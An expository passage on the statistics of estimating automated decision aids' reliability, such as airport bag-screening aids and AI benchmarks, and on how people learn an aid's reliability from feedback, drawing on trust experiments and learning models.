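Suppose an airport uses an automated aid to check X-ray images of bags for guns. Once the airport specifies which bags, conditions and period it cares about, and what counts as correct, the aid has a single reliability. A screener who works with the aid and a researcher who tests it can only estimate that reliability, because they see only some of the aid's verdicts, and by chance it may do better or worse on those than it usually does.

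Chance makes both the screener's expectation and the researcher's score less accurate, so the score is a faulty standard for judging the expectation. The correlation between them tends to be too low if the screener and researcher watched different verdicts, and it can be much too high if they watched the same ones.

### What a few runs establish

Call each verdict on a bag a run, and suppose the aid gets 20 runs out of 20 right. An aid with a failure rate of *q* gets through *n* independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability drops to 5%:

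(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *q* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

The bound is 13.9% for 20 runs and 1.0% for 300. An aid that misjudges one bag in seven would still have a perfect record over 20 bags about one time in 20. Doctors use a shortcut, the rule of three, which puts the bound at 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 patients in which nobody had a suspected side effect, and warns that zero detected events doesn't mean zero risk. It also advises readers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for side effects. The same question applies to automated aids, because an airport that never opens the bags its aid has cleared will record no misses, however many there are.

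Even 300 perfect runs show little about misses if weapons are rare. If 5% of the bags contain a weapon, only about 15 of the 300 runs test for misses, and detecting all 15 weapons is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 18%.

Calculating a failure rate requires the number of runs as well as the number of failures. Pan and colleagues mention the Air Canada chatbot that gave wrong information about bereavement fares. They use incidents like this to classify the causes of failure, but don't calculate failure rates from them, because nobody has published how often the systems were right.

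Most records contain some failures, and researchers then usually report an interval around the success rate. The textbook interval adds and subtracts about two standard errors, where the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) and *p* is the observed rate. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of large samples follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this interval can fail badly on small tests of AI models. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, the standard error is zero and the interval is a single point, as if the model could never be wrong. If it answers 18 correctly, the interval runs from 77% to 103%, above the maximum possible score.

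They simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions with known success rates. Even with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, a formula from 1927, or a Bayesian interval of the kind described below. The Wilson interval is 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20, and 70% to 97% for 18 out of 20. The 84% is slightly below the 86% implied by the bound above because a two-sided interval reserves only half of its 5% error for each side. The software described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports no statistics at all for fewer than 15 items.

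Large tests often include categories with only a few problems. Bowyer and colleagues note that FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, had around 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three. A user who cares about one of those small categories can learn almost nothing from the test about a system's reliability in it.

### When twenty runs are worth four

These calculations assume that the runs are independent. An AI agent might attempt four tasks five times each and succeed every time. If it always succeeds or always fails at a given task, the 20 runs provide only as much information as four. With no failures in four tasks, the failure rate on other tasks of the same kind could still be as high as 53%.

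NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, which is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. Repeating the same questions can make the estimate of benchmark accuracy almost exact, but it helps less with generalized accuracy, because that estimate also depends on which questions happened to be chosen. NIST tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and found wider uncertainty intervals for generalized accuracy, so a clear difference between two models on the test questions may not be clear for the larger population.

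Detecting a small difference in reliability takes many runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates how many times researchers must repeat an evaluation to have an 80% chance of detecting that one agent is better than another. A difference of 2 percentage points takes about 9 runs per agent, and a difference of 1 point takes 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. A user who tries to compare two similar agents after working with each for a week is in a worse position than these researchers, who give both agents the same tasks.

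### Combining a short record with earlier knowledge

A screener who has seen a new aid get three bags out of three right shouldn't expect it to be right every time. She can estimate its reliability better with a *beta distribution*, which describes how probable each value between 0 and 1 is. Its parameters are *a* and *b*, and its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). After *s* correct verdicts and *f* wrong ones, Beta(*a*, *b*) becomes Beta(*a* + *s*, *b* + *f*). Chung and Yang's model of trust follows the same rule, except that each success or failure can add more or less than one to its parameter.

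Suppose the screener's belief about the reliability of any unfamiliar aid is Beta(3, 1). She expects it to be right 75% of the time, as if she had already seen it judge three bags correctly and one wrongly. She then watches two aids.

| | Record | Raw success rate | Updated belief | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New aid | 3 out of 3 | 1.00 | Beta(6, 1) | 6/7 = 0.86 |
| Familiar aid | 95 out of 100 | 0.95 | Beta(98, 6) | 98/104 = 0.94 |

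The familiar aid ranks below the new one on raw rates but above it on updated expectations. The evidence is still far from conclusive, since her updated beliefs imply a 71% chance that the familiar aid is more reliable.

Each expectation is a weighted average of the raw rate and the starting expectation:

expectation = *w* × raw rate + (1 − *w*) × starting expectation, where *w* = *n*/(*n* + *a* + *b*)

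For the new aid, *w* is 3/7, so her earlier expectation still counts for more than what she has seen. For the familiar aid, *w* is 100/104, so the earlier expectation hardly matters. Statisticians call this pull towards the average *shrinkage*. The calculation does not show whether people learn this way.

### How shrinkage helps tracking

Raw success rates are not calibrated. Suppose the reliabilities of luggage aids in a large market follow a Beta(10.5, 3.5) distribution, which has the same mean (0.75) and variance (0.0125) as the four invented aids. If a researcher tests every aid on 20 bags, the aids with a raw success rate of 100% will be right about 90% of the time from then on (30.5/34), and those with a raw success rate of 50% will be right about 60% of the time.

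*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing the best option in an experiment, explains why. Each option's average is an unbiased estimate by itself, but the highest average tends to be too high because options that had good luck are more likely to come first. Suppose an airport tests four aids on 20 bags each and buys the one with the best score. If all four are actually right 80% of the time, the winner will score 89% on average, and readers of the test report will expect too much of the aid.

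Shrinkage removes this error if it has the right strength. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) points out that any informative starting belief produces some shrinkage, and the result is calibrated when the analyst fits that belief to the actual spread of the things being measured. The screener's Beta(3, 1) has the right average for this market but three times the actual variance. She would expect 96% from an aid with a perfect record over 20 bags, which is 6 points too high. Fitting the spread requires a fair number of systems, and four aids would give only a rough estimate.

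*Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026) gives a weight of the same form for normally distributed scores. It depends on the number of runs, *n*, and on the ratio of a single run's chance variance to the variance of the true values. In the market of luggage aids, the chance variance of one run averages 0.175 and the variance of the true values is 0.0125, so the ratio is 14 and *w* = *n*/(*n* + 14).

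If the researcher tests every aid on the same number of bags, *w* is the same for all of them. Shrinkage then applies the same linear transformation to every score, so it does not change their correlation with true reliability. It improves calibration but not tracking, just as adding 20 points to each of Cleo's estimates would.

This changes when the records differ in length. Suppose half the aids have records of 5 bags and half have records of 100. The raw rates correlate 0.64 with true reliability, because the rates from short records vary widely by chance and obscure the pattern in the long ones. Shrinkage raises the correlation to 0.76 by moving the short-record rates most of the way to the average, which reduces the effect of chance, while hardly moving the long-record rates. This is a case of the recalibration result, applied to records rather than people's opinions, and here calibrating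 the estimates makes them track reliability better.

Pulling estimates from short records towards the general average works as described only if the length of a record is unrelated to how good the aid is. If airports quickly drop bad aids, a short record suggests that the aid is bad, and pulling its estimate all the way towards the average would be a mistake.

### Why noisy scores lower a correlation

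A researcher who wants to know how well someone's expectations track reliability has to use scores in place of the true reliabilities. Charles Spearman worked out how this substitution affects a correlation in 1904. *Charles Spearman* (Revelle, 2014) describes how he split each observed score into a true score and an error. Spearman argued that the weak correlations psychologists had found between simple mental tests and school achievement reflected poor measurement more than weak relationships.

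Let *f* be a person's expectation of an aid, *R* the aid's reliability, and the score its success rate over *n* runs that the person has not seen:

score = *R* + chance error

The chance error averages zero for an aid of any given reliability, and it has no connection with *f*. It therefore adds nothing to the covariance:

cov(*f*, score) = cov(*f*, *R*)

It does add to the variance of the scores. One run of an aid with reliability *R* has a variance of *R*(1 − *R*), and averaging over *n* runs divides this by *n*:

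var(score) = var(*R*) + (average of *R*(1 − *R*))/*n*

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives:

corr(*f*, score) = corr(*f*, *R*) × √(var(*R*)/var(score))

The ratio under the square root is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the aids. Psychologists call it the "reliability" of the score, but *signal share* is less confusing here. In the market of luggage aids, with 20 runs each, the variance of the scores is 0.0125 + 0.175/20 = 0.02125. The signal share is 0.0125/0.02125 = 0.59, and its square root is 0.77. If someone knew every aid's reliability exactly, their estimates would therefore have a correlation of only 0.77 with the scores. With 100 runs per aid, the correlation would be 0.94.

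Statisticians call this loss *attenuation*. It is far worse when the aids are similar in reliability, as at the airport that bought only aids between 88% and 91% reliable.

| Runs per aid | Aids 60% to 90% reliable | Aids 88% to 91% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.76 |

Each figure is the correlation between perfectly accurate expectations and the scores, over many aids with the same mean and spread. A researcher who tested the similar aids on 100 bags each and found a correlation of 0.34 might conclude that the screeners knew little about them, even though perfectly accurate expectations would give the same correlation.

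Testing more aids doesn't reduce attenuation. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*, show this for laboratory tests of self-control, where the people tested take the place of the aids. The fewer trials each person completes, the further the correlation falls on average. Adding people only reduces the scatter around that lower figure, so researchers with many people and few trials end up very confident of a number that is badly wrong. In an illustration with 200 people and realistic amounts of noise, a true correlation of 0.78 fell to 0.33.

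Chance variation in the correlation is also a serious problem, particularly with few systems. With 30 aids, an observed correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.89. With four aids, the interval runs from about −0.7 to 0.99, which is too wide to be of much use, however many bags each aid has judged.

Noisy scores also add apparent error to expectations that are exactly right. Ana's expectations equal the aids' reliabilities, but a researcher who compared them with scores from 20 runs would find a typical error of 9 percentage points, all from noise in the scores. With 100 runs, the apparent error would be 4 points. Her measured bias would still be about zero, because the errors in the scores cancel when averaged over many aids.

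### Correcting for the noise

Spearman's correction reverses the last formula:

corr(*f*, *R*) = corr(*f*, score)/√(signal share)

If the observed correlation is 0.60 and each aid's score comes from 20 runs, the corrected figure is 0.60/0.77 = 0.78.

People's answers are noisy too, since a screener asked on two days may give different figures for the same aid. The full correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of two signal shares, one for the scores and one for the answers. Someone who wants to know how well the screener's stated figures track reliability should correct only for the noise in the scores. Correcting for both estimates how well her underlying opinion tracks reliability, and nobody has observed that opinion.

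A researcher can estimate the signal share by subtracting the variance that chance should produce from the variance of the scores, or by measuring everything twice and correlating the results. *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes*, a study of yeast, uses the second method. In the example, splitting each aid's 20 runs into two sets of 10 would give two scores that correlate 0.42. A standard formula for the effect of doubling a test's length, 2*r*/(1 + *r*), converts this to 0.59, the signal share for all 20 runs.

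The correction is right on average but can be far off in a given study. An observed correlation of 0.85 with the same 20-run scores would be corrected to 1.11, which is impossible. Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, attribute such results to sampling error, which the correction magnifies along with the correlation. In a simulation by Rouder and colleagues, the true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected correlations ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about 10% were greater than 1. The researchers had hoped more elaborate statistical models would solve the problem, but these did somewhat better and were still imprecise.

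The signal share is also only an estimate. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* (Moss, 2026) shows that the usual interval for a corrected correlation can be too narrow because it is calculated as if the signal share were known. In one group of simulations, with strong correlations, noisy scores and data that didn't follow a bell curve, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 52% to 82% of the time. Moss's wider interval contained it 87% to 92% of the time. Where it is feasible, running each aid more times is much better than making a large correction.

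### When the belief and the score share the same luck

All of this assumes that the person hasn't seen the runs used to compute the score. Suppose instead that a screener watches each aid judge 20 bags and expects it to keep judging correctly at exactly the same rate, and that a researcher scores the aids on the same 20 bags. The correlation between her expectations and the researcher's scores is 1. But 20 bags give only an imprecise estimate of each aid's true reliability, so her expectations correlate with true reliability at 0.77.

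If every aid were right exactly 75% of the time, some would still, by chance, do better than others over 20 bags. The screener would rank them by those results, her ranking would match the log, and the researcher would report that she perfectly tracked differences in reliability that don't exist. The correlation between her ranking and the aids' accuracy on new bags would be about zero.

Saccenti and colleagues derive the general rule that an error that raises or lowers both measurements together adds to their covariance. Such an error can inflate a positive correlation or even make a negative one look positive. Their examples come from biochemistry, where a mistake in preparing a sample can distort every substance measured in it. The log of 20 bags can distort both measurements in the same way.

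For the original market of aids, the results depend on which runs the researcher uses:

| What the researcher compares the screener's expectations with | Correlation |
|---|---|
| True reliability | 0.77 |
| The same 20 runs | 1.00 |
| 20 separate runs | 0.59 |
| 100 runs that include the screener's 20 | 0.82 |
| 100 separate runs | 0.72 |

Correlations from separate runs are too low, but only because of attenuation, which the researcher can correct. Dividing 0.59 by 0.77, or 0.72 by 0.94, recovers the true 0.77. The same correction would make a correlation from shared runs worse, raising it from 1.00 to 1.30. The remedy is therefore to score reliability on runs the person hasn't seen, then correct for noise. For the same reason, an airport needs a fresh test to learn how good its winning aid is.

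Shared runs are the right standard when the researcher wants to know whether screeners notice and remember how often an aid was right. Screeners' judgments should then be compared with the record they saw. High agreement would show that they observed the aid well, but not that they know how it will perform next month.

Researchers can also avoid the problem by setting an aid's reliability themselves. If the program makes each verdict correct with a probability of 80%, they can compare participants' expectations with 80% rather than with a score. However, a participant who happened to see only 13 correct verdicts out of 20 would seem to underestimate the aid. If the program instead makes exactly 4 errors in every 20 verdicts, every participant sees the set rate.

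### What a study should report

To interpret a correlation between expectations and measured reliability, a reader needs to know how many runs each system's score is based on. Studies of AI agents should report the number of different tasks separately from the number of attempts at each. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers the testing of robots, also recommends that researchers record the model and software versions.

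Each score needs an interval, and so does the correlation. Draft guidance from NIST recommends intervals or standard errors for benchmark scores in general, according to Executive Gov. One common method is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed runs and recalculates the result for each sample. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) uses it to put intervals on the differences between AI coding agents. Bowyer and colleagues found that the bootstrap works poorly for short records, and if an aid got 20 out of 20, no new sample can include a failure. Resampling runs also leaves the set of systems unchanged, so a researcher who wants to generalize to other systems has to resample the systems too.

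A study should report the spread of the systems' reliabilities alongside the correlation, because a narrow range tends to lower the correlation (restriction of range). The spread should be an estimate for the true reliabilities, with the variance due to chance subtracted, because chance makes the raw scores vary more than the true reliabilities do. The study should also report whether participants had seen any of the runs used to calculate the scores.

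A report that met these requirements might state that screeners' expectations of 30 aids correlated 0.60 with the aids' scores, with a 95% interval of 0.31 to 0.79. It would add that each score came from 100 bags that no screener had seen. It would also state that the true reliabilities had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and that correcting for noise in the scores raises the correlation to 0.64.

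## How well people learn reliability by watching a system succeed and fail

If a luggage screener opens every bag after an automated aid has classified it, she learns each time whether the aid was right. This *outcome feedback* gives her the same kind of record a researcher would use to estimate the aid's reliability. In experiments with such feedback, people generally come to expect more of reliable aids than of unreliable ones. But they often underestimate how reliable the aids are, and a single error can change their expectations substantially.

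### Estimates that move the right way and stop short

In three experiments published in 2022, Jack Hutchinson and colleagues had a total of 260 students classify ships on a simulated display with help from an automated aid. For each ship, a student chose one of six types, saw the aid's recommendation, accepted or rejected it, and then learned the right answer. The student then used a slider to estimate the probability that the aid's next classification would be correct.

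In the first experiment, the aid was right 90% of the time for one group and 60% for the other. After 40 ships, its reliability changed to 75% for both groups and stayed there for the remaining 80. Nobody told the participants about the change. At first, they underestimated the aid's reliability. After the change, both groups' estimates moved towards 75% but didn't reach it. Participants also gave lower estimates just after the aid made a mistake.

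Participants may have reasoned soundly even though their estimates didn't reach 75%. Someone who gave every recommendation equal weight would have counted 36 correct out of 40 and then 60 out of 80 in the better group, or 80% overall. In the other group, they would have counted 84 out of 120, or 70%. Those estimates would have been sensible if the aid had never changed, as participants had good reason to assume.

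The drop after each mistake is harder to justify. The program fixed the number of correct recommendations in each block of eight ships, at six after the change. The aid was then right about six of the last seven ships in a block (86%) if it was wrong about the first, but only five (71%) if it was right about the first. Participants lowered their estimates when the aid was slightly more likely than usual to be right. They couldn't have known this, and the habit may serve people well outside the laboratory, because a scanner fault or a bad software update produces errors in clusters.

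The early underestimation may be partly due to the slider, which returned to 50% before every answer. If participants left it there one time in ten, their average estimate would be 86% for an aid they believed to be 90% reliable and 59% for one they believed to be 60% reliable. The gap between the groups would shrink from 30 points to 27, so failing to move the slider would both add a negative bias and reduce measured sensitivity.

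The other two experiments used larger changes. *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) reports that a spell of low reliability lowered people's estimates of the aid's reliability even after it had recovered. In one of these experiments, participants heard at the start that the aid had been 90% reliable in the past. It was right 90% of the time for 40 ships, fell to 70%, 50% or 30% for the next 40, and then returned to 90% for the last 80. Weighting all 160 recommendations equally would give a final estimate of 85%, 80% or 75%, depending on the size of the fall, so a simple tally would also stay below 90% after the aid recovered. Staying cautious may even be wise, since an aid that has had one bad spell could have another.

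Participants' acceptance of advice did not always match their stated estimates of the aid's reliability. In the first experiment, the group with the 60% aid accepted advice at rates that followed its true reliability more closely than their estimates did. They may have known more than their estimates showed. But like Holland and colleagues' participants, they had already given their own answers, so they could have accepted more advice from a better aid simply because it agreed with them more often. In the later experiments, Hutchinson and colleagues found that low reliability widened the gap between estimates and acceptance.

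### Noticing a silent loss

A screener who relies on an aid for months needs to notice if it gets worse. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, estimated how far reliability has to drop before people report it. They reanalysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid, in 12 scenarios each. A training phase, usually of 60 verdicts, showed participants the aid's initial reliability, either 75% or 90%. Over the next 100 verdicts, its reliability either stayed the same or was 5 or 10 percentage points lower, with no on-screen notice of a change. Participants checked the aid's outputs and pressed a "Failure" button when they first judged that it had permanently got worse.

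The researchers fitted a curve to the probability that a participant had pressed the button by a given point, and defined the detection threshold as the loss at which that probability reached 50%. For aids that started at 75%, the threshold fell from 18.2 points after 20 verdicts to 2.5 points after 100. For aids that started at 90%, it fell from 15.7 to 4.6 points. Both 20-verdict figures are extrapolations, since no aid lost more than 10 points. According to the fitted curves, a typical participant had only a 14% chance of reporting a 10-point loss within 20 verdicts, whichever level the aid started at. This is unsurprising, because a 10-point loss adds an average of only two errors in 20 verdicts.

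A falling threshold doesn't show that people became more sensitive. A report can't be withdrawn, so the probability of having made one can only rise with time, even for an aid that hasn't changed. The fitted curve gives the log-odds of a report at zero loss, which after 100 verdicts were −0.788 for aids that started at 75% and −2.359 for those that started at 90%. Converting these to probabilities gives the rate of false reports:

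1/(1 + *e*<sup>0.788</sup>) = 31% and 1/(1 + *e*<sup>2.359</sup>) = 9%

After 20 verdicts, the same calculation gives about 2% and 1%. So part of the drop in the threshold came from people who would have pressed the button anyway.

These figures describe a typical participant, but people varied widely in how readily they reported a failure. With an aid that stayed 75% reliable, someone one standard deviation more willing to report a failure than the typical participant would have made a false report 75% of the time, and someone one standard deviation less willing would have done so 6% of the time. The model's false-report rates, averaged over everyone, are about 38% and 18%.

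A useful comparison is with an ideal observer who knows the aid's starting reliability exactly, counts its errors over all 100 verdicts, and reports a loss of reliability if the count exceeds a limit. If we set that limit so that the observer makes false reports as often as the typical participant, we can compare how often each detects a real loss.

| Starting reliability | Loss | Typical participant reports a failure | Ideal observer reports a failure |
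|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | none | 31% | 31% |
| 75% | 5 points | 68% | 73% |
| 75% | 10 points | 91% | 95% |
| 90% | none | 9% | 9% |
| 90% | 5 points | 55% | 57% |
| 90% | 10 points | 94% | 93% |

On this comparison, people were close to the limit of what 100 verdicts can reveal. (The one figure above the ideal observer's is within the error of the fitted curve.)

The table also helps explain the effect of a good start. Tan and colleagues suggest that a highly reliable aid gives people a stronger expectation, so they dismiss its early errors as chance and need a larger loss before they report one. The higher threshold reflects a stricter standard for reporting, since false reports were much rarer. But the ideal observer's threshold also rises, from about 2 points to about 4, when held to that stricter standard. Participants were also better at distinguishing a 5-point loss from no loss when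 the aid had started at 90%, because five extra errors are easier to notice when one expects 10 than when one expects 25.

The comparison assumes that the starting level was known and that errors occurred at random, and either assumption may be wrong. An ideal observer who had to learn the starting level from 60 training verdicts alone would need losses of about 3.5 and 6.7 points to reach a 50% chance of a report. Participants needed smaller losses, and for the 90% aids the difference exceeds the margin of error. Nobody can do better than an ideal observer with the same information, so participants must have had more information. Each starting level appeared in six scenarios, which would have helped. If the program fixed the number of errors in each scenario, as in the ship experiments, someone who counted perfectly could have identified every loss without any false reports, and participants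 fell far short of that.

### Why the last error counts for so much

A standard model of how people and animals learn from experience, the *delta rule*, produces drops like those in the ship experiments. After each verdict, the person moves the estimate part of the way towards what just happened:

new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *α* is the learning rate. With *α* = 0.1, an estimate of 90% rises to 91% after a success and drops to 81% after a failure. Each verdict's influence shrinks by a tenth with every new one, so old experience soon has little effect. If the aid's reliability changes, the person's estimate will, on average, have moved 88% of the way to the new level after 20 verdicts.

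Adjusting this quickly makes the person's estimate noisy. For an aid that stays at 90% reliability, the estimate would typically be off by about 7 points in either direction, however long the person had worked with it. In the invented market of luggage aids, where reliability has a standard deviation of 11 points, the person's expectations would correlate 0.76 with reliability, about as well as if she had seen only 19 bags per aid. Giving recent results more weight doesn't bias the estimate, though, because when an aid is right nine times in ten, nine rises of 1 point balance one fall of 9.

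A single learning rate can't easily explain both the strong reaction to the latest error and the lasting effect of a bad spell. With *α* = 0.1, 80 good verdicts would erase all trace of what came before. Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, offer an account that may do better, in which people have no special mechanism for judging machines and simply remember what happened. Each experience leaves a memory of the situation, the choice and the outcome. To form an expectation, a person blends the outcomes of past experiences, and those that come to mind most easily count most. How easily a memory *i* comes to mind depends on its activation:

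*A*<sub>i</sub> = log(sum of *t*<sub>j</sub><sup>−*d*</sup>) + noise

The sum covers every occasion on which the person had or recalled that experience, *t*<sub>j</sub> is the time since each occasion, and *d* sets how fast memories fade. Frequent and recent experiences therefore weigh most. Experiences similar to the present situation also weigh more, so a screener looking at a cluttered bag would mainly recall how the aid did on other cluttered bags.

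Lebiere and colleagues built the model from an experiment in which people searched aerial images for a target. On each trial, they could ask an automated assistant or a human commander for a pointer. The assistant answered at once but was right only 70% of the time, while the commander was always right but took five seconds. The model reproduced people's choices well, and its internal estimate of the assistant's reliability was similar to their ratings.

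The difference between these ways of learning shows up in the ship experiment where reliability fell to 30% and recovered. In a simplified version of the memory account with *d* = 0.5, each verdict's weight is 1 divided by the square root of its age, so one from four ships ago counts half as much as the latest, and one from 100 ships ago a tenth as much. Ignoring what people expected beforehand, the three rules predict:

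| How the person weighs past verdicts | Effect of the 40th verdict being wrong instead of right | Average estimate after the last ship |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 2.5 points | 75% |
| Delta rule, *α* = 0.1 | 10 points | 90% |
| Fading memories | 9 points | 80% |

Only the model with fading memories produces both a large reaction to the latest verdict and a lasting loss of trust after the bad spell. This doesn't prove that people learn this way, because if half the participants followed the delta rule and half kept an equal count, the group's average would show both effects even though no single participant did.

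People may also learn less about each aid when they meet several at once. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), participants sorted shapes with help from aids, each represented by its own avatar, and received feedback after each trial. An aid's reliability affected performance when the aid had a session to itself. When the aids were mixed at random, reliability mattered less and the correctness of each suggestion mattered more. These results concern performance, so they only hint at what participants expected.

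### Why estimates run low

Recency doesn't change the average estimate, so something else must explain the underestimation. Zhang and colleagues review a common explanation, the "perfect automation" schema. On this account, people expect a machine to be flawless, so its errors shock them and influence their estimates disproportionately.

Expecting perfection isn't enough by itself to make people underestimate reliability. Someone who expects too much at first but updates ideally ends up with an estimate slightly above the true reliability, because the initial expectation keeps some weight. The schema leads to underestimation only if violated expectations make people give each error too much weight. An experiment by Barg-Walkow and Rogers, which Zhang and colleagues describe, suggests that high expectations can also raise estimates, as they would in ideal updating. Participants in a simulated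 warehouse were told that their aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, when it was always 75% reliable. Those told 60% or 75% underestimated it, while those told 90% were more accurate. The exaggeration roughly cancelled people's pessimism, so at least in this task, training that described the aid accurately would have produced worse estimates than training that overstated its reliability.

Another explanation is that errors are more noticeable than successes, especially errors on easy cases. A screener is likely to notice and remember it if the aid misses a knife that anyone could see. That error may be weak evidence that the aid also misses hidden knives, because cases that are easy for people aren't always easy for machines. The AI models that Kelly and colleagues tested got some questions wrong that people find easy, yet the same models can answer questions most people can't.

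False alarms and misses could also affect expectations differently because false alarms are more conspicuous. A false alarm interrupts the screener and sends her to search a harmless bag, whereas she may never learn of a miss. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*, made the two kinds of error equally conspicuous in a simulated drone task. Both then lowered trust, but they had different effects on whether people acted on alarms and whether they relied on the system when it was silent. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* varies both how much people see of a decision aid and how conspicuous its errors are. Because it measures calibration and sensitivity separately, it can distinguish errors that make people too pessimistic from errors that help them tell a good aid from a bad one.

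### Counting failures more heavily than successes

The model of trust that Chung and Yang fitted to individual ratings comes from Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*. Because successes and failures have separate weights in it, *w*<sub>s</sub> and *w*<sub>f</sub>, it can represent the idea that errors count for more. Over many verdicts from a system with a constant reliability *r*, the starting values stop mattering and trust settles at:

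*rw*<sub>s</sub>/(*rw*<sub>s</sub> + (1 − *r*)*w*<sub>f</sub>)

If the weights are equal, they cancel and trust settles at *r*. In ideal updating, both weights are 1. Larger equal weights only make the starting expectation fade faster and leave the person more certain than the evidence warrants. Unequal weights cause a permanent error, because a person who gives failures extra weight will settle below the true reliability no matter how long she watches the system. In one of Guo and Yang's illustrations, *w*<sub>s</sub> is 20 and *w*<sub>f</sub> is 50.

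| Actual reliability | Where trust settles | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 48% | −22 points |
| 80% | 62% | −18 points |
| 90% | 78% | −12 points |

If we read trust as an expectation, this person is badly biased, but her expectations have a correlation of 0.998 with reliability. She is also too sensitive, because her expectation rises by 30 points when reliability rises by 20, from 70% to 90%. She resembles Cleo, who underestimated every luggage aid but ranked them perfectly, except that adding 20 points to each of Cleo's estimates would have corrected them. Extra weight on failures does much less harm to tracking than the noise from overreacting to the latest verdict.

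Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who had looked for threats in drone images with the help of a detector that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. The participants had rated their trust in the detector after each of 100 trials. The model used each person's first ten ratings, every tenth rating after that, and the other participants' data to predict that person's remaining ratings. Its typical error was about 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 10 and 14 for two earlier models. For most participants, a failure affected trust more than a success did.

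The model ignores the order of successes and failures, as ideal updating does for a system that never changes. It therefore can't reproduce the strong influence of the latest error in the ship experiments, and someone who followed it would be slow to notice a decline after a long good record. Guo and Yang list the assumption of constant reliability among the model's limitations. The model also predicts trust ratings, which may not be on the same scale as reliability, so the shortfalls in the table aren't clearly mistakes.

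The largest group in Chung and Yang's experiment gave successes slightly more weight than failures. With that group's average weights, trust in a detector that is right 66% of the time would settle at about 70%. With the average weights of the "disbelievers", who gave failures far more weight, it would settle at 11%. If everyone in these two groups had their group's average weights, average trust would be 57%, which is 9 points too low, even though nearly four in five people would trust the detector slightly too much. A small number of very distrustful participants may therefore explain why an experiment finds too little trust on average.

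Some experiments find no underestimation. Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues, in *Do I Trust a Machine?*, report that users of a simulated quality-monitoring system perceived its accuracy correctly and adjusted their trust to it. Yu et al. (2019) found that users' trust started at different levels but came close to the system's accuracy after repeated interactions. Differences in the scales used or in the mix of people could explain part of the disagreement with other studies.

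Chung and Yang examined whether personal characteristics predict who will learn well from feedback. Disbelievers tended to score higher on neuroticism and to expect less benefit from the technology, while people whose trust fluctuated unpredictably tended to be more extraverted. Using seven such characteristics, they predicted which of the three groups a person belonged to with 70% accuracy. However, 91 of their 130 participants were in the largest group, so guessing that group for everyone would have been just as accurate.

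## How people judge reliability when they never learn the right answers

At a security checkpoint, nobody opens most of the bags that an automated aid clears, so screeners rarely find out whether the aid was right. People who ask an AI model about an unfamiliar subject often don't find out either, and a college that uses software to choose applicants never sees how the rejected ones would have done. Without learning the outcomes, people can compare the system's answers with their own or judge them by how the system presents them. Either method can work, but each depends on something the person usually can't check.

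### How much agreement is worth

Suppose a screener judges every bag herself before she sees the aid's verdict. She is right with probability *a*, the aid is right with probability *r*, and their errors are independent. On a yes-or-no question they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is:

*q* = *ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*)

Solving for the aid's reliability gives:

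*r* = (*q* + *a* − 1)/(2*a* − 1)

If she is right 80% of the time and agrees with the aid on 68% of bags, the aid's reliability is 0.48/0.60, or 80%. She can work this out without opening any bags. However, she needs to see nearly four times as many bags to reach the same precision as someone who learns the right answers, because many of the disagreements come from her own mistakes. If she were right only half the time, she would agree with any aid on half the bags and learn nothing about its reliability.

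She also has to know how accurate she is. If she thinks she is right 95% of the time, she will infer that the aid is right 70% of the time, and if she takes her own answers as the truth, she will infer 68%. If she is too modest and thinks she is right only 70% of the time, she will overestimate the aid and infer that it is right 95% of the time.

The next table applies the same reasoning to the four invented aids, for a screener who is really right 80% of the time.

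| | Aid 1 | Aid 2 | Aid 3 | Aid 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual reliability | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 75% |
| Inferred if she thinks she is right 95% of the time | 57% | 63% | 70% | 77% | 67% |
| Inferred if she thinks she is always right | 56% | 62% | 68% | 74% | 65% |

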